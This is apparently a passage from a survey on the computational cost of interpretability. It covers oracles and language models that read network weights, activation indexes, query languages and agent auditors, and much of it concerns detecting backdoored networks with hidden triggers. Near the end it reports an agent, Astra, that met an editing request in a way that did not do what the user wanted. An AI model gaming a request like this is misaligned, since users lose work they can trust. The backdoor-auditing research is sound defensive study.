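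After training, a question takes one forward pass of the studied model plus about one pass of the oracle for each token of its answer. More varied training data improved the oracles' answers to unfamiliar questions, and on several auditing tasks the best oracles matched other methods that use a model's internals. But an answer in words has no reconstruction error to measure, and a fluent answer may come from the oracle's prior knowledge rather than from the activations. One check is to swap in activations from a different prompt and see whether the answer changes. The oracle also needs an input, so it cannot reveal a trigger that nobody has tried.

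Kabra and colleagues therefore trained a 3-billion-parameter model, the oracle, to read the weights of transformers with about 2,000 parameters instead. They first trained it to predict a target transformer's output on a given input. When the oracle had to reproduce a whole MLP block in one pass, its accuracy plateaued at 45%, which a classifier could reach without using the weights. Accuracy rose to 99% after they split the work into five oracle passes and used ordinary code for the steps in between.

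This shows that the oracle can use the weights, but simulating a target this way takes millions of times more arithmetic than running it. In the formula, c₁ is larger than c₀, so using the oracle as a simulator never saves computation, however many questions it answers.

They then trained an oracle to answer diagnostic questions, such as whether a network has dead neurons, using about 4,400 networks with harmless defects. Its training included no backdoors (hidden responses to a trigger), but it still gave a backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a clean one 93% of the time. Across four kinds of backdoor, including ones designed to avoid detection, it did so 81% of the time. Simple statistics of the weights did better on some kinds but much worse on others.

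At a setting that caught 94% of networks with the main kind of backdoor, the oracle also flagged 20% of clean networks. If one network in 100 had that kind of backdoor, only about one in 22 flagged networks would have it. For a target this size, with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and a one-token trigger in a known position, directly testing every token in 100 contexts takes less arithmetic than the oracle needs to process a single token. Reading weights could save computation only on larger targets with longer triggers, where Kabra and colleagues have not shown that their method works.

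### Giving a language model only the weights

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a general language model not specially trained for the task, could read a small network's weights as text and tell which game the network played. Ahmed (2026) tested this kind of reading with Claude Opus 5.5 on image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. Claude received every weight, rounded to three decimals, but had no tools and could not run the networks.

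| Training pictures | What Opus 5.5 read from the weights | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (vehicles and animals) | The outputs form two groups | The right dataset |
| CIFAR-10, with the outputs reordered | The same groups at their new positions | The right dataset, but wrong names for all nine pairs of classes it interpreted |
| Japanese characters | Greyscale strokes | Handwritten digits |
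| Satellite pictures | A feature for dark green favours output 4 (trees) | Output 4 is "frog" |
| Fast food | Light training | CIFAR-10 |

Opus 5.5 could do local arithmetic. Ahmed had stopped one network after three training steps, and Opus 5.5 inferred the number of steps from a statistic that starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its value at each step. The statistic had fallen to about 0.729, or 0.9³. But Opus 5.5 filled in the meaning of the outputs from familiar datasets. It gave 70% confidence that the satellite network, which was 99.57% accurate, classified animal photographs.

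Ahmed ran most tests only once and never asked for the output on a particular input, so the study does not show that the model was unable to trace a computation. But according to its own answers, the model read the first and last layers closely and sampled the middle.

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) reproduced the MIT result and found a similar limit. Astra and Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 of their trials, but did no better than chance on shuffled weights. Much of the information was in the first layer, where a person can see the same board layout in a simple heatmap of the weights. On a new network trained to play Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes and named the game, but failed to identify which action hits a mole.

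In 10 of 10 trials, Astra also picked out a small language model that had learned a hidden trigger during training, given a clean model for comparison. When the trigger came from extra training afterwards, Astra was right in 7 of 10 trials, which could be luck. It never found the trigger itself. Noticing that two sets of weights differ suspiciously is much easier than finding an input that produces a given output.

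### Weights or computation

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, separated the benefit of seeing weights from the benefit of being able to calculate. They trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients and planted a relationship in the data, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes 6. Astra then had to describe what each network computed.

| Weights in the network | What Astra had | Relationships recovered |
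|---|---|---|
| 353 | Weights as text | 12 of 12 |
| 1,217 | Weights as text | 5 of 6 |
| 3,457 | Weights as text | 4 of 6 |
| 353 to 38,401 | Weights and a calculator | 27 of 27 |
| 3,457 and 38,401 | A calculator and the network's predictions only | 12 of 12 |

The results without tools come from runs with a one-sentence system instruction. When Astra had a calculator, it did equally well with and without the weights. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes a similar contrast in the MIT work. Astra failed all four attempts to spot a flattering language model from weights alone, but succeeded on all three pairs of models when it had a tool for inspecting attention.

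Predictions were enough in Liu and Yang's tests because the planted relationships affected many patients and changed smoothly. A few thousand well-chosen predictions reveal such a pattern, but would almost certainly miss a response to one input in a trillion. Weights can also help when queries are scarce. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), Liu and Yang report that Opus 5.5, working without tools, named the planted flaw in 16 of 18 small radiotherapy networks and did worse when given a limited number of predictions instead of the weights.

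### Stored activations and query languages

Some questions can be answered from a record of earlier runs, without a new model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes TransformerLens, a software library that saves activations during a forward pass and lets researchers replace them. An index is more useful for repeated questions over a large collection of text.

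Finding the passages where a feature is most active in 8 billion tokens requires running the model on all of them. If we store a list of these passages for every feature as we go, we only have to run the model once for all such questions. By the second question, this index has saved most of the computation needed to build it. Storing the raw activations from one place in Gemma 2 9B would take about 110 terabytes. If an SAE has 50 active features per token and we store each feature's number and strength in eight bytes, the index takes about 3 terabytes.

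A system can also store less and recompute some activations. *DeepEverest* (He, Daum and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that groups inputs by how strongly they activate each neuron and reruns the network only on the groups that could contain the answer. It reports answering queries up to 63 times faster with less than 20% of the storage of a full record. An index still covers only its stored inputs, which may not include the one that activates a feature most.

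A formal query language lets users state what they want to know without writing a new program for each question. In *Query Languages for Neural Networks* (2024), Grohe, Standke and colleagues compare two kinds based on logic. A black-box language can refer only to the function F that the network computes, as in "there is an input x with F(x) > 1". A white-box language treats the network as a database of neurons and weighted connections, and can add up values across it. For example, it can express the heatmap of the game networks, which gives each input the sum of the squared weights of its outgoing connections.

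The white-box language cannot directly range over all possible inputs, because they are not in the database. But Grohe and colleagues prove that it can express every black-box query built from linear conditions, for networks with a fixed number of layers and piecewise linear activation functions such as ReLU. This does not make the reachability problem easy, because each query is written for a fixed number of inputs, and even a short query can take too long to answer when that number is large. With two inputs, 100 ReLUs in one layer divide the possible inputs into at most 5,051 regions, and the network is linear in each. With 20 inputs, there can be about 7 × 10²⁰ regions.

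### Reusing an interpretation

Researchers can also spread the computation over several networks by interpreting a small model and showing that a larger one works the same way. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two models share an interpretation without knowing what it is. They alter parts of each model that do not affect the behaviour, producing variants that should use the same method as the original. They count the two models as equivalent if the activations of one model's variants are as similar to the other model's activations as to those of their own original.

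On the task of choosing the right name, the scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. The result suggests that an explanation of Pythia-160M would also apply to Pythia-2.8B, which takes about 17 times as much computation to run. However, to make the variants, Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that earlier researchers had already found in both models, so the test saved the work of interpreting the larger circuit but not of finding it.

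### AI agents as interpreters

An AI agent can choose experiments, run them and revise its hypotheses, work that used to take a researcher's time. Liu and Yang describe two earlier systems of this kind. FIND tests agents on functions with known descriptions, and the agents captured a function's overall shape better than its local details. MAIA gives a model tools for experimenting on image networks.

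Goworek and colleagues asked two agents to write a Python program equivalent to a network that plays the game Breakout. The agents could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network. Opus 5.5 took about six minutes and Astra about four, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. But Astra had written this network itself, as a set of rules, using only 815 of its 20,486 weights. Training usually gives nearly every weight a non-zero value, so this result is weak evidence about trained networks.

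In another test, Liu and Yang trained a network on records that left out some deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra with a calculator found this group in all six attempts. A script that tried combinations of patient characteristics found it in under a second, though it placed the age limit at 70. The script's writers knew what kind of group to look for, whereas Astra designed its own search. In the earlier tests, Astra took a median of 13 minutes to describe a network. If an audit by Astra also took 13 minutes and a person needed two hours to write the script, the script would save time from the tenth network onwards.

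Agents can also satisfy a request without doing what the user wanted. Liu and Yang asked Astra to edit the network so that one group's risk score rose by exactly 1.6 and nobody else's changed. Astra raised everyone's score by 0.8, which minimises the largest error but leaves the gap between the groups unchanged. Automation does not change the complexity of a query. An agent still has to search for a trigger, and anyone relying on its answer still has to check it.

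### Narrow questions or full explanations

Barez and colleagues distinguish pragmatic interpretability, which aims at specific safety tasks, from ambitious interpretability, which aims at a complete account of how a network works. Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for the pragmatic kind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team recommends starting from a problem that matters, choosing a measurable proxy task, and trying the simplest method first. Earlier that year, it had reported that simple linear classifiers detected harmful requests better than methods based on SAE features.

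A practical test makes the amount of computation predictable. A researcher can check whether a detector catches 95% of harmful prompts by running it on 10,000 labelled ones, without finding the smallest circuit or proving anything about every input. However, the measurable task may be a poor stand-in for the real problem.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that a real understanding of mechanisms is more likely to carry over to new situations and future models. He pointed to weight-sparse networks as evidence of progress. The break-even formula explains part of the disagreement. A full explanation takes an enormous amount of computation up front, which makes sense only if it answers many later questions, including ones nobody has thought of yet. If models change so quickly that each explanation answers only a few questions,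 narrow tests take less computation. But no number of narrow tests would answer a question about every possible input, so someone who needs that answer cannot choose between the two approaches by comparing computation alone.
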